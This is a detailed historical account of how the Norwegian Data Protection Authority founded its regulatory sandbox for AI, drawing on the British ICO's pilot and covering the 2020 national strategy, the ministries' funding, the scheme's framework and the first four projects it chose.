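# The founding of the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's regulatory sandbox for artificial intelligence

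## Regulatory sandboxes, the British model and Datatilsynet's proposal of 2019

In 2020 Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, opened a regulatory sandbox for artificial intelligence, in which its staff give selected organisations free advice on building AI systems that comply with privacy law. The government had announced the scheme that January in its national AI strategy. Datatilsynet had proposed it in 2019, modelling it mainly on a British scheme.

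A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator works closely with selected organisations on new products for a limited time. The idea began in finance, according to *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned from the consultancy Agenda Kaupang. Financial supervisors in several countries let firms test a product on a limited number of customers for a limited period under close supervision. If the product failed, few people were harmed and the supervisor had observed the failure directly. Norway's financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet, opened its own sandbox in December 2019. Twelve firms applied and it admitted two in April 2020, according to *Regulatoriske sandkasser som virkemiddel for innovasjon* (Chaffey, 2020), slides by a state secretary in the government.

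The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* also uses the word more loosely, to cover both changes in the law that permit trials and close follow-up by a supervisory authority. Norway changed the law for trials of self-driving vehicles. An act in force since January 2018 lets applicants depart from the ordinary rules, and by November 2020 the authorities had issued more than 40 permits. The British and Norwegian data protection sandboxes offer only follow-up. Neither grants exemptions, as the social scientists Paul and Åm (2025) point out in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, a study of the Norwegian scheme. An exemption would let a company do something otherwise illegal, whereas guidance only helps it find out sooner whether its plan is legal.

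### Datatilsynet before the sandbox

Datatilsynet dates from 1980 and is independent. The Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation ("the Ministry") funds it but does not direct its enforcement of privacy law. Its director, Bjørn Erik Thon, wrote in its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2019* (2020), that it is both supervisor and ombudsman, meaning that it enforces the law and argues for privacy in public debate. It can demand explanations, inspect organisations, forbid a use of data and impose fines. For the most serious breaches, fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It has used these powers against the state, banning the health authorities' contact tracing app for Covid-19 in the summer of 2020, as Paul and Åm recount.

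Datatilsynet's mandate also includes giving advice, but in 2019 it had little capacity to do so in depth. It had 52 people at the end of the year, including six students and one apprentice. Organisations reported 1,916 data breaches to it that year, up from 349 in 2017. It gave inspections low priority, partly to deal with those reports and partly because it was writing a new inspection method. It also stopped answering requests for guidance by email because the replies took too much staff time.

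New legislation had also ended a process that brought many projects to Datatilsynet early. Under Norway's Personal Data Act of 2000, organisations needed a licence for certain uses of data. The rules that replaced it in 2018 abolished the licences, which Datatilsynet describes as a move from checking in advance to checking afterwards. A partial substitute is prior consultation, which an organisation must seek when it finds that a planned use of data could carry a high risk for the people concerned. Datatilsynet received five requests for it in 2019 and had two more from the year before, but only two of the seven met the formal conditions. A developer with an unusual system could therefore call the helpline and perhaps get a guidance meeting, but might hear nothing more until someone complained or Datatilsynet carried out an inspection.

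### Why AI strains the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in Norway through the Personal Data Act of 2018. It does not forbid AI, but its principles suit organisations that know what they want data for before they collect them, whereas machine learning often starts with existing data.

Using personal data without a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a task in the public interest, is illegal even if the product is useful. The rule of purpose limitation also requires an organisation to decide and state its purpose when it collects the data, and restricts later use for other purposes.

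According to the Ministry's strategy, Norwegian rules at the time gave no clear legal basis for using one patient's data in another's care without consent. This affected hospitals that wanted to train diagnostic models on records they had made to treat patients. Researchers could get an exemption from the duty of confidentiality, but only for research. A hospital could therefore develop a tool lawfully but be unable to use it lawfully on the ward if the tool still needed the research patients' data to work.

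Asking everyone for consent is an imperfect solution because people may refuse or later withdraw, and the Ministry warned that datasets built on consent will mostly be incomplete or skewed. Public agencies that collect data under a statute have fuller records but may use them only as the statute allows, which in practice left them little room to run AI on their own data.

Data minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. Developers often cannot say in advance which variables a model will need, so they are tempted to include everything. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021) describes this problem among participants in the British authority's sandbox. ICO staff told them to use data that identified nobody where they could, to give evidence for each inclusion of personal data, and to start with trials limited by area, period or number of people. Some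 participants wrongly believed that the law no longer applied because they had encrypted or hashed their data. Such data remain personal as long as the organisation keeps the key that would identify people again.

Transparency, the duty to tell people what happens to their data, is hard to meet when a model's output depends on patterns that its developers cannot easily describe. When Datatilsynet presented its sandbox in November 2020, the right to an explanation was first on its list of suitable topics (Laumann, 2020, *Hvorfor en sandkasse om personvern og KI?*, slides by a Datatilsynet staff member).

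How these principles apply to a given system is often a matter of judgement, and a developer who judges wrongly risks a heavy fine. Chaffey presented this as the government's case for a sandbox, arguing that complicated rules and strict sanctions can hold innovation back. The argument is plausible, but his slides include no figures on how many projects firms or agencies had dropped for this reason.

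### The ICO's pilot

The British data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asked for views on a sandbox in autumn 2018, held a workshop in London early in 2019 and opened a pilot, the "beta phase", to applications in March. Applicants had to show that their product used personal data in an innovative way, would benefit the public and fell in a "grey area" of data protection law. The ICO kept the subject areas broad so as not to limit demand. It later counted 65 applications, though *ICO Announces First Data Protection Sandbox Participants* (2019), by the law firm Hunton, gave the number as 64. In July 2019 the ICO named the ten organisations it had chosen, including the Greater London Authority, the drug company Novartis and FutureFlow, a start-up that tracks suspicious flows of money.

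Each participant signed terms, received a visit from ICO staff and agreed a plan for the work. The advice was free. Much of it came as "steers", informal opinions on particular legal questions, and a participant leaving the sandbox could ask for a "statement of regulatory comfort", as Inside Global Tech's *ICO Opens Beta Phase of Privacy Regulatory Sandbox* (2019) explains. When FutureFlow left, the ICO's view was that the company's platform probably did not breach the law, on the evidence seen in the sandbox. According to the ICO, this helped FutureFlow find partners.

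Companies that join a regulatory sandbox show their unsolved legal problems to the body that can fine them. Before the pilot opened, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank attached to Hunton, predicted in *Regulatory Sandboxes in Data Protection* (2019) that applicants would worry about trade secrets and enforcement, and asked for safeguards. The ICO responded in its press release of March 2019 by promising "some comfort from enforcement action". According to its guide for applicants, *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful*, this meant only that an inadvertent breach during development in the sandbox would not immediately lead to regulatory action, as long as the participant kept up a cooperative dialogue.

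Such a promise does not change the law, but it blurs the line between guidance and exemption. Paul and Åm cite a related objection by Genicot, another researcher on AI sandboxes, to the EU's AI Act, which spares sandbox participants from fines if they follow their plan in good faith. Genicot argues that if companies may test risky systems on real people without strict enforcement, they have an exemption in practice. This objection applies less to the ICO's comfort, which covers only accidental breaches.

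Heathrow Airport is an example of how the ICO handled a participant that wanted more than the law allowed. Heathrow planned to let passengers check in bags and board by facial recognition. A camera at the bag drop would take a picture, turn it into a template of the face and compare that with the passport photograph. At the gate, a second camera would match the passenger against the first template, so passengers would not have to show their passports again.

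Heathrow first needed a legal basis. It hoped to rely on a 2009 amendment to British immigration law that required it to use biometrics in certain shared departure lounges, where passengers might otherwise swap boarding passes. In November 2019 the ICO advised that this duty did not cover all passengers and pointed Heathrow to consent, which must be explicit for biometric data. Heathrow thought that asking passengers to press "yes" to an on-screen consent statement would slow them down. It proposed instead to treat passengers as having consented if they joined a clearly signed queue and scanned a boarding pass. ICO staff saw that this might conflict with their guidance, but they let Heathrow draw up a test plan and were prepared to revise the guidance if the method worked. In February 2020 they judged the plan largely inadequate. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020) records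 that Heathrow shelved the plan and left the sandbox in March, and that the on-screen statement was the method the ICO would accept. Heathrow tested neither method on passengers in the sandbox, although a live test had been one of its four objectives.

TrustElevate, a company that checks the ages of children under 16 and verifies their parents' consent, is the example closer to AI. The Ministry's strategy describes its project as a model that uses AI to check the ages of young people who want to use social media. The project produced fewer public results. The ICO reports that nine of the ten participants completed the pilot. TrustElevate was apparently the one that did not, since it is missing from the ICO's lists of exits for 2020 and 2021.

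The ICO had expected all nine participants to leave the sandbox by September 2020, but the pandemic delayed the work, and they left between June 2020 and March 2021. Afterwards the ICO narrowed the subjects it would take and replaced the single batch of participants with rolling admission. It also added a short expression of interest before the full application, because some applicants had complained of putting much work into applications that failed. The ICO found that participants often misunderstood basic points, such as who in a chain of partners was legally responsible for the data, and that staff had to clear these up before they could reach the novel questions. The ICO's own figure for participants' satisfaction is 90 per cent.

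### How the idea reached Norway

Datatilsynet began lobbying for regulatory sandboxes a few years before the 2020 strategy, according to Paul and Åm. Officials told them that the idea was partly inspired by a trip to England and exchanges with the ICO. Their account relies on interviews with three of the agency's officials in autumn 2024, some five years after the event, and does not date the trip. The ICO only began consulting on its sandbox in autumn 2018, so if the lobbying did start years before 2020, Datatilsynet took up the idea while the British scheme was still being planned or had only just opened.

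The officials also recalled hoping to see up close how companies used AI and to help with responsible innovation. This fits what Datatilsynet was saying at the time, as promoting privacy-friendly innovation was one of six goals in the plan it had adopted in 2017. In 2019 it also had to defend itself in a public quarrel over "deadly privacy", the charge that too strict a reading of the rules kept patients from treatment. Datatilsynet rejected the charge and offered to cooperate with its critics, but its director noted with some disappointment that few accepted. A scheme for solving such problems jointly would have had obvious appeal, though no document links the proposal to that quarrel.

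On 1 November 2019, more than two months before the strategy appeared, Datatilsynet sent the Ministry an outline of a regulatory sandbox for privacy and artificial intelligence. The outline is known from the Ministry's *Tildelingsbrev 2020* (2020), a letter of 6 May 2020 in which the Ministry cites the outline's date and subject and funds a preliminary project in line with it. The letter does not describe the outline's contents, so it is uncertain whether Datatilsynet had by then settled on guidance without exemptions, or on how many projects to take.

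On 1 November 2019, Datatilsynet could have known little about the results of the ICO's sandbox. The ICO had approved Heathrow's plan only a month earlier and would give the airport its first steer five days later. No participant had finished. Datatilsynet could copy only the procedure, with its open call, small group of participants and free advice from the regulator's own staff. The National Law Review's *Regulatory Sandboxes are Gaining Traction with European Data Protection Authorities* (2021) describes the Norwegian sandbox as following the ICO's framework. The ICO says that it helped to inspire Norway's scheme, and Laumann lists it among the many bodies that advised Datatilsynet before the opening.

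The Ministry already saw the problem in similar terms, though it had not yet openly backed the same remedy. In its letter of 20 December 2019 setting Datatilsynet's tasks for 2020, the Ministry (2019) called the reuse of personal data for new purposes a valuable source of knowledge and warned that cheap access to large amounts of data could put privacy under strain. The strategy, published the following month, included a box describing the ICO's sandbox, with Heathrow and TrustElevate as examples and Datatilsynet credited as the source.

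## The announcement in the January 2020 strategy and the money that followed

The government announced the sandbox in the strategy's chapter on the conditions for AI in Norway, which also discussed laws that might hinder its use. The Ministry promised to review such laws and wanted public agencies to have more freedom to use their own data. It described sandboxes as primarily a means of promoting responsible innovation.

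Norway already had both kinds of scheme that the Ministry called sandboxes. One kind was trials under amended laws, usually within a limited area or period, and the Ministry gave self-driving vehicles and autonomous ships as examples. The maritime authorities set up a first test area for ships in 2016 and later approved two more, and an act of 2019 lets operators apply to sail autonomous ships along parts of the coast. Public bodies could also use a more general act on pilot schemes, which let them ask the Ministry for permission to depart from laws and regulations for up to four years while they tried out new ways of working. The government said it would consider whether this act gave enough room for testing AI.

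The Ministry cited the sandbox that Finanstilsynet had opened a month earlier as its example of close follow-up by a supervisory authority. According to Chaffey, the initiative for that sandbox came from the Storting, Norway's parliament, in 2018. It was meant to help Finanstilsynet learn about new financial technology and help the firms learn what the rules required of them.

The Ministry added that it "makes little sense to talk about one regulatory sandbox for AI", because AI systems have too little in common and fall under different laws and authorities depending on what they do. Software in a surgical robot comes under the rules for medical equipment, on which the Norwegian Medicines Agency gives guidance, while an autonomous ship needs permission under the law on harbours and fairways. A sandbox run by Datatilsynet could therefore settle only some of a developer's legal problems. A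 hospital might get a clear answer about its patients' data and still need approval for the device. The government said it was open to requests for more sandboxes, which should be run by whoever was best qualified to test the systems. For smart cities, that might be the local authorities.

In one sentence, the government committed to establishing a regulatory sandbox for data protection under Datatilsynet. The Ministry gave no budget, opening date or number of places, and did not explain how participants would be selected. Its text box on the ICO's sandbox was the only indication of how such a scheme might work. The box mentions the "comfort from enforcement action" that the ICO offered, but the Ministry did not promise the same in Norway.

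The strategy implies that participants would have to obey the law in full, though it does not say so outright. The Ministry explained that trials that depart from the law need a basis in statute, and it proposed no such statute for data protection. Norway could hardly have passed one alone, because the GDPR is European law. The Ministry acknowledged this limit later in 2020, when it wrote that a new government commission on privacy could propose improvements only within the international rules that bind Norway.

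The sandbox therefore could not solve some of the problems described in the same chapter. A hospital with no legal basis for reusing patient records would still have none after six months of advice. The strategy left that problem to legislation, which the Ministry of Health and Care Services was considering.

### The four purposes

The Ministry gave four purposes for the sandbox, and each depends on an assumption about how advice to a few organisations would have wider effects.

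The first concerns enterprises, which would understand the requirements better and so need less time to get from development and testing to the market. This assumes that legal uncertainty delays projects, which will be true of some but not of others that lack money, data or customers. The Ministry also expected systems developed in the sandbox to serve as examples for other enterprises. This works only if outsiders can see how a participant solved its problem, which a company may prefer to keep from its competitors. Officials from the funding ministries later told Stenstadvold and colleagues that Datatilsynet had to publish all results, so that nobody gained a competitive advantage by taking part.

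The authorities would learn too, because seeing new systems early would let them identify risks sooner and then write guidance on how the rules apply. This is probably the strongest argument for a sandbox over an ordinary helpline, since staff who follow a project for months see technical details that a caller would leave out. The benefit to others depends on how typical the project is, since even excellent advice on an unusual system may not help anyone else.

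Third, authorities and industries could find out which sectors needed their own standards. The idea seems to be that if several banks, for example, run into the same question, a common standard would answer it for all of them. But someone has to see several projects from one sector to notice such a pattern, and a small sandbox with participants from many sectors is poorly suited to this. The Ministry did not discuss the conflict between covering many sectors and seeing several projects from each.

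Finally, individuals and society would benefit because developers would create new solutions "within responsible parameters". This is more a hoped-for result of the other three benefits than a separate one. People gain only if a system reaches them and treats their data better than it would have without the advice. The Ministry proposed no role in the sandbox for the people whose data the systems would use.

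*Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, still presents these purposes as the objectives of the Norwegian scheme.

Datatilsynet responded on 14 January 2020. *Norwegian data watchdog welcomes privacy safeguards in national AI strategy* (2020), the news service MLex's summary of the official statement, reports that the authority welcomed the strategy, especially its emphasis on AI that respects individual privacy, and was awaiting the government's proposal for the sandbox. Datatilsynet had submitted its own outline to the Ministry ten weeks earlier. The government had now committed itself publicly, but Datatilsynet still had no assignment or funding.

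### From project money to a running budget

Norwegian ministries set an agency's funding, tasks and reporting duties for the year in an allocation letter (*tildelingsbrev*). Datatilsynet's letter for 2020, which the Ministry had sent on 20 December 2019, did not mention a sandbox. It gave Datatilsynet 66.478 million Norwegian kroner (NOK), including an increase of NOK 7.8 million, mainly for its work under the new privacy rules.

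The first sandbox money came in a supplementary letter of 6 May 2020, nearly four months after the strategy. The Ministry granted NOK 3 million for the preliminary project based on Datatilsynet's outline, and asked for a status report and a plan for further work by the end of the year. It did not promise money for 2021 or 2022, saying only that it would return to the question in the ordinary budget process. Datatilsynet therefore had to prepare the sandbox without knowing whether it would have the money to run it.

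The government approved the Ministry's budget bill for 2021, *Prop. 1 S (2020–2021)* (2020), on 21 September 2020. In it, the Ministry wrote that it was now making it possible to set up the sandbox, with money from its own budget for IT policy and contributions from several other ministries. It also presented the sandbox as a way to support value creation in business. The bill's table of new digitalisation measures worth NOK 1.5 billion lists items as small as NOK 1.7 million but omits the sandbox, probably because the Ministry could pay its share from an existing budget item.

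The bill is unclear about how the sandbox would be funded. On one page the Ministry named the IT policy budget and the other ministries as the sources of funding, but on the next it wrote that Datatilsynet's ordinary appropriation would cover running the sandbox as well as the authority's regular tasks. The Ministry proposed to raise that appropriation by only NOK 9,000, so any sandbox costs charged to it would have left less money for other work.

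The Ministry's allocation letter of 14 January 2021, *Tildelingsbrev 2021* (2021), gave Datatilsynet NOK 4 million from the Ministry and permission to charge NOK 1 million of its costs to each of five other ministries, which together covered welfare, health, education, business and transport. *Tildelingsbrev 2022* (2021) kept almost the same arrangement for 2022 but raised the labour ministry's share to NOK 1.2 million. The table gives the sums in millions of kroner, with Datatilsynet's ordinary budget for comparison.

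| Source of funding | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local Government and Modernisation | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Labour and Social Affairs | – | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Health and Care Services | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Education and Research | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trade, Industry and Fisheries | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Transport | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Sandbox, total** | **3.0** | **9.0** | **9.2** |
| Datatilsynet's ordinary budget | 66.5 | 66.7 | 69.8 |

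The NOK 9 million for 2021 was a substantial addition to Datatilsynet's ordinary budget of NOK 66.66 million, equal to 13.5 per cent of it. It was a small sum for the government, which also proposed NOK 16 million in its 2021 budget for Datafabrikken, a new service to give small and medium-sized businesses easier access to data and to tools such as AI.

Because the funding was shared, the Ministry paid less than half the cost in 2021 and 2022, and five other ministries had a reason to take an interest in the results. But the scheme depended on all six ministries agreeing each year to pay for something that none of them ran. The sandbox did not get permanent funding until 2023.

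In the same letter of January 2021, the Ministry also told Datatilsynet to try to reduce its number of employees and to justify any increase by special circumstances. This complicated the funding, because running a sandbox takes almost entirely staff time. Datatilsynet could presumably have argued that the sandbox was a special circumstance, but the Ministry did not say that it was.

### The case for the money

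In the 2021 letter, the Ministry justified the funding by repeating Chaffey's November argument about complicated rules and strict sanctions. It added that many organisations therefore hesitate to use the room for manoeuvre that the GDPR and the Personal Data Act may allow them. In the sandbox, they could get guidance on developing solutions that were both innovative and lawful.

This argument concerns the loss when nobody carries out a lawful project. Suppose an agency wants to use a model that the law probably permits. Its lawyers cannot rule out a breach and the possible fine is large, so the managers drop the idea. Advice from the authority that would impose the fine can change that decision in a way that a private law firm's advice cannot.

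In the budget bill four months earlier, the Ministry had written instead that many seemed to find the rules hard to understand and follow, so the potential in data might go partly unused. That passage did not mention fear of sanctions. Better guidance for everyone would help if the rules are merely difficult, but if organisations are afraid, much depends on how Datatilsynet treats those that come forward with a problem. The 2021 letter contains no instructions on this.

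The Ministry's description of the sandbox also changed. In the strategy, it wrote that there would be opportunities to test new technologies. A Stortinget committee report from the 2020–2021 session likewise describes a place to develop and try out technology within safe limits. By January 2021 the Ministry was promising only guidance, which was closer to what NOK 9 million could fund.

It is hard to tell how common the fear was. The Ministry cited no survey of organisations in either document, although in the bill it quoted a survey of citizens, whose trust in the public sector's handling of their privacy had fallen from 67 per cent in 2017 to 63 per cent in 2019. Datatilsynet collected about NOK 4.1 million in fines and penalties in 2019, less than half of what the sandbox would cost in 2021. This suggests that organisations were reacting more to Datatilsynet's powers than to its past use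 of them. That does not make the fear unreasonable, because the GDPR had applied for only a short time and a cautious manager would consider the maximum fine as well as the fines so far.

### Four reporting duties and few other conditions

In return for the money, the Ministry asked for a report on the sandbox by 1 July 2021 and for the same information in the annual report. Datatilsynet had to give at least:

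- the number and type of projects it had admitted
- its reasons for choosing them and, where relevant, for turning others down
- the expected benefit for the organisation, for society and for Datatilsynet itself
- the estimated use of resources on each project

The Ministry repeated these duties for 2022. They would show whether Datatilsynet was spending the money on sensible projects, but only loosely matched the strategy's purposes. Datatilsynet had to report the benefits it expected, but had no explicit duty to check later whether they had occurred. The Ministry did not ask whether participants reached the market sooner, whether other enterprises had copied their solutions, or whether any sector needed a standard. It also did not set a target for the number of projects.

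The officials whom Stenstadvold and colleagues consulted said this restraint was deliberate. They did not want to steer Datatilsynet in detail, because it must be able to work without influence from ministries or other political bodies. They also knew little about sandboxes, had no specific expectations of this one, and thought Datatilsynet was better placed to find a suitable design. Their main condition was that both public and private organisations should be able to get guidance.

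The evidence for this is plausible but thin. The evaluators heard from four ministry representatives, three of them by email, some two years after the decisions. Datatilsynet's independence is a good reason for a ministry not to choose the participants or influence the advice they receive, but a weaker reason not to ask how many other organisations had used the results, since asking would not have interfered with Datatilsynet's judgement. Unfamiliarity with sandboxes seems the better explanation here, because officials who did not know what a sandbox could achieve could not sensibly set targets for it.

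The evaluators concluded that Datatilsynet had run the scheme in line with the ministries' guidelines and expectations, but these were so few that it would have been difficult not to follow them. Datatilsynet had not waited for detailed instructions. The sandbox was already open to applications when the Ministry sent the letter of 14 January 2021, and the first deadline was the next day.

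## The rules, the first call for applications and the four projects chosen

Datatilsynet prepared the sandbox in the second half of 2020, using the NOK 3 million the Ministry had granted in May. According to Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2020*, a project group with staff from several professions ran the work, and a new project leader started in late September. The agency's senior managers acted as a steering group, which approved the project's mandate and received monthly progress reports.

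The managers wanted existing staff to work in the sandbox, so they advertised for three lawyers, two technologists and a communications adviser to take over part of those employees' daily work. Datatilsynet's *Årsrapport for 2021* lists six temporary posts connected with the sandbox at the end of that year. With temporary contracts, Datatilsynet could staff the scheme without permanently adding employees at a time when the Ministry wanted fewer.

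The pandemic disrupted much of Datatilsynet's other work planned for 2020. The agency completed one of three priority projects, scaled down another and dropped the third. The sandbox stayed on schedule, and Thon wrote that separate funding had largely kept it from affecting the agency's other tasks.

### What outsiders asked for

Datatilsynet invited suggestions on its website, met organisations individually and held six online workshops. About 60 organisations contributed. The ICO and Finanstilsynet also shared internal documents from their own sandboxes.

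One of the consultation meetings took place on 29 October 2020. Juristforbundet, the Norwegian lawyers' association, followed up with a letter from its Tech Forum, an expert group on digital technology. The letter gives only the day and month, so the year is inferred from the consultation, which took place in autumn 2020.

The forum wanted to know when developers may use sensitive data, such as health data, for machine learning, and how to assess privacy risks at each stage from data collection to launch. It asked Datatilsynet to publish problems and conclusions while the projects were still running, as examples, questions and answers, and step-by-step methods. It believed many organisations thought the privacy rules were stricter than they are.

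Two of its requests concerned possible harm from the sandbox itself. One was that Datatilsynet counteract any distortion of competition, since a company that gets months of free advice from the regulator has an advantage over its rivals. Publishing the results reduces that advantage but does not remove it, because the rivals get the answer later and it concerns someone else's product.

The forum also warned against unnoticed shifts in the balance of interests behind the law. It said that anyone who proposed a change as a result of the sandbox should state openly whether it would alter that balance. The warning applies to guidance as well as to new rules, because staff who interpret an unclear provision with a company hear the company's case at length and may hear little from the people whose data it wants to use.

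Datatilsynet summarised the advice it had received in slides from February 2021, part of *Hva og hvorfor regulatoriske sandkasser*, a joint presentation by Arkivverket (the National Archives) and two other agencies with sandboxes. Contributors had asked it to share its reasoning as well as its results, involve users, create networks and show with real examples how to comply. Datatilsynet later published a plan and an exit report for its projects, but it might have done so without this advice, as the ICO was already publishing reports.

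### Aims and principles

Datatilsynet published its rules in a framework. Stenstadvold and colleagues summarise the version in force in spring 2023, which mostly matches descriptions from the time of the first call. The overall aim is to stimulate the development and use of ethical and responsible AI from a privacy perspective. Datatilsynet adopted the strategy's definition of AI, which is broad enough to include fairly ordinary software. It covers any system that acts on its interpretation of data to reach a given goal, whether or not the system adapts as it goes.

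Datatilsynet took most of the benefits that it promised organisations and society in the framework from the strategy: a better understanding of the law, examples for others to follow and responsible development. It left out the strategy's hope of a shorter path to market and added that protecting fundamental rights should give people reason to trust the services.

Datatilsynet expected to learn how organisations use AI, and planned to apply that knowledge to its guidance, casework, advice on new law and inspection methods. Participants would therefore be helping to train the authority that might later inspect them or their competitors. This is a sensible use of public money, but it might deter cautious companies.

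Under the framework's three principles, responsible AI must be lawful, ethical and secure. DataEthics.eu's *Sandbox For Responsible Artificial Intelligence* traces these principles to the EU's expert group on trustworthy AI and explains what each requires.

A lawful system complies with all applicable law. In the sandbox this mainly means the GDPR, the Personal Data Act and other rules that Datatilsynet enforces, including those on police registers, health registers, medical research, patient records, camera surveillance and employers' access to staff email. If a project raises questions under other laws, such as the Public Administration Act, Datatilsynet can bring in the responsible authority.

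The ethical principle centres on fairness and transparency. People should understand when a machine has made or contributed to a decision, and be able to learn the reasons for the result. Developers must make the system traceable so that others can audit it. Participants should also ask whether using AI is right even where it is legal. Fairness and transparency are legal duties under the GDPR, so Datatilsynet can enforce much of this principle, but it can only advise on whether a legal use of AI is right.

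Security has a technical and a social side. An AI system should work as planned, withstand faults and attacks, and keep the risk of accidental and deliberate harm low. It should also be possible to check the system's accuracy and reliability.

### From project plan to exit report

The participant and Datatilsynet begin each project by writing a plan that sets out what guidance the participant needs and how the work will proceed. Over the next three to six months they hold three to five workshops. Datatilsynet's team can include lawyers, technologists, social scientists and communications staff. In 2021 each project had a manager who spent about half their working time on it, and two or three colleagues who spent less.

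Much of the work can go into a data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of risks to people that the GDPR requires before an organisation starts a high-risk use of personal data. The team helps the participant find the problems and suggests legal and technical solutions, but the participant remains responsible for the assessment. In a couple of the first projects, Datatilsynet also ran focus groups with people who would use the system or be subject to it, which partly addressed the Tech Forum's worry about one-sided discussions.

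When a project ends, Datatilsynet is mainly responsible for writing a public exit report. The reports took a lot of work, and after the first round Datatilsynet considered changing their format.

Datatilsynet offers no exemptions from the law and does not approve products. Participants may ignore its advice, and its conclusions are not binding decisions, according to *NAV*, Datatilsynet's web page about one of the first projects. One official told Paul and Åm that a sandbox "is not a compliance check". A company therefore cannot present its exit report to customers as a certificate, and it bears the legal risk if it has misjudged the rules.

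Datatilsynet offered a series of meetings. It does not provide a test platform or other technical infrastructure. Its slides from February 2021 were unclear about this, because they defined a sandbox as a controlled test environment for organisations that want to experiment. That definition fits some financial sandboxes but not Datatilsynet's.

Datatilsynet said it did not intend to take corrective measures against organisations while they were in the sandbox. Under the GDPR, such measures include warnings, orders, bans and fines. *Norway’s DPA encourages and invites sandbox applications* (Dresner and Linkomies) reported this position when the scheme was new. The wording left Datatilsynet free to act if it found something serious, and covered only the period of participation. The GDPR obliges the authority to deal with complaints from individuals, which is probably one reason it did not promise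 more.

### What Datatilsynet took from the ICO

By the time DataEthics.eu described the Norwegian sandbox, the ICO had completed four projects, so Datatilsynet could draw on some results as well as the ICO's internal documents. It kept the main features of the ICO's scheme: an open call, a small and varied group of participants, free advice, an individual plan and a requirement of public benefit. The table shows where the two schemes differed.

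| | ICO pilot | Datatilsynet, first round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Any innovative use of personal data | AI only |
| Applications and places | 65 and 10 | 25 and 4 |
| Planned duration | July 2019 to September 2020 | Three to six months per project |
| Enforcement during participation | No immediate action over an inadvertent breach if the participant cooperates | No intention of taking corrective measures |
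| On leaving | Statement of regulatory comfort on request | Public exit report, with no approval |

The Norwegian statement on enforcement is broader than the British one because it is not limited to accidental breaches. In practice the difference may be small, because participants who mostly attend workshops have fewer chances to break the law than companies that test their products on the public.

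The difference in what participants received when they left probably matters more. The ICO's opinion had helped FutureFlow find partners, whereas Datatilsynet gave its participants a document written largely for others. That document fits Datatilsynet's emphasis on spreading the lessons, but it makes taking part less valuable to a company that wants to reassure investors. Datatilsynet's projects were also shorter, which left little time to test a solution and revise it, as Heathrow had hoped to do.

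### The first call and how Datatilsynet chose

The sandbox was launched in autumn 2020, but Datatilsynet accepted applications only from 1 December. It opened the call with an online seminar whose speakers included Linda Hofstad Helleland, the minister responsible for digitalisation. About 400 people followed the seminar, and about 60 attended an information meeting on 16 December. Applicants had six and a half weeks to apply, until 15 January 2021.

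To qualify, a project had to:

- use AI or otherwise concern it, whether the applicant was developing the system or buying it ready-made
- benefit individuals or society
- be able to gain from taking part
- fall under the authority of the Norwegian Datatilsynet

The last condition in the slides from February 2021 was only a "connection to Norway". The later wording is stricter. A foreign company with Norwegian customers has a connection to Norway, but under the GDPR the authority in the country of its main European establishment normally takes the lead.

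These conditions exclude few serious applicants. Finanstilsynet set stricter ones for its own sandbox, asking for something genuinely new and for evidence that the service depended on a place there. Datatilsynet chose among its applicants mainly by two further criteria. It preferred projects whose questions mattered to other organisations, especially where it was truly unclear how to apply the rules, and it wanted a mix of public and private participants, large and small.

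An internal committee with members from different professions interviewed every applicant. An external reference group helped to judge the benefit to society. It had members from four bodies:

- Innovation Norway, the state's agency for business development
- Norsk Regnesentral, a research institute for computing and statistics
- the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud
- Tekna, a trade union for graduates in science and technology

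Datatilsynet's senior managers, acting as the steering group, made the final choice. The reference group had no member from a privacy or consumer organisation, although Datatilsynet had consulted the Norwegian Consumer Council in the autumn. The Ombud came closest to representing the people whose data the systems would use.

Datatilsynet received 25 applications, 14 from the private sector and 11 from the public sector. The slides list 21 of the applicants, including a university hospital, a municipality, a meal-kit company, the state gambling company Norsk Tipping and the foundation that runs betting on horse races. Datatilsynet had planned for three or four projects and chose four, or 16 per cent of applicants, almost the same share as the ICO admitted. The projects started in late March.

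Datatilsynet told Stenstadvold and colleagues that many applicants in the first two rounds mainly wanted help with their legal basis and were less concerned with the topics it wanted to explore. The evaluators inferred that some applicants had misunderstood what a regulatory sandbox was. That may be so, but the applicants seem to have understood their own difficulties well enough, since the strategy had described legal basis at greater length than any other problem, and it was on the agenda of at least three of the four projects that Datatilsynet chose.

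The Ministry had asked Datatilsynet to explain each year's choices. In its annual report for 2021, Datatilsynet explained only the selection as a whole. It said it had looked for a range of organisations and for privacy questions relevant to others who use AI. The four projects fit this description. Two came from companies and two from the public sector, and they concerned health, workplace security, welfare and schools. However, with only one project from each field, they were unlikely to show which sectors needed their own standards.

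In the autumn, Datatilsynet had consulted both public-sector applicants and the partners in the schools project, so they may have had a better idea than others of what it was looking for. But it had consulted some 60 organisations with an interest in AI, so some overlap was likely. At least one other applicant it had consulted, the company goscore, did not get a place.

### What the four projects proposed

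Age Labs, a young company, applies machine learning to biobank samples with the aim of detecting age-related diseases earlier. It looks for signs of disease in epigenetic data, which show how the body switches genes on and off. In the sandbox it wanted to find out how far it could use AI for this purpose and whether anonymisation would help. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, so successful anonymisation would remove many of the legal obstacles. But it is difficult to anonymise the data without destroying the detail that the model needs.

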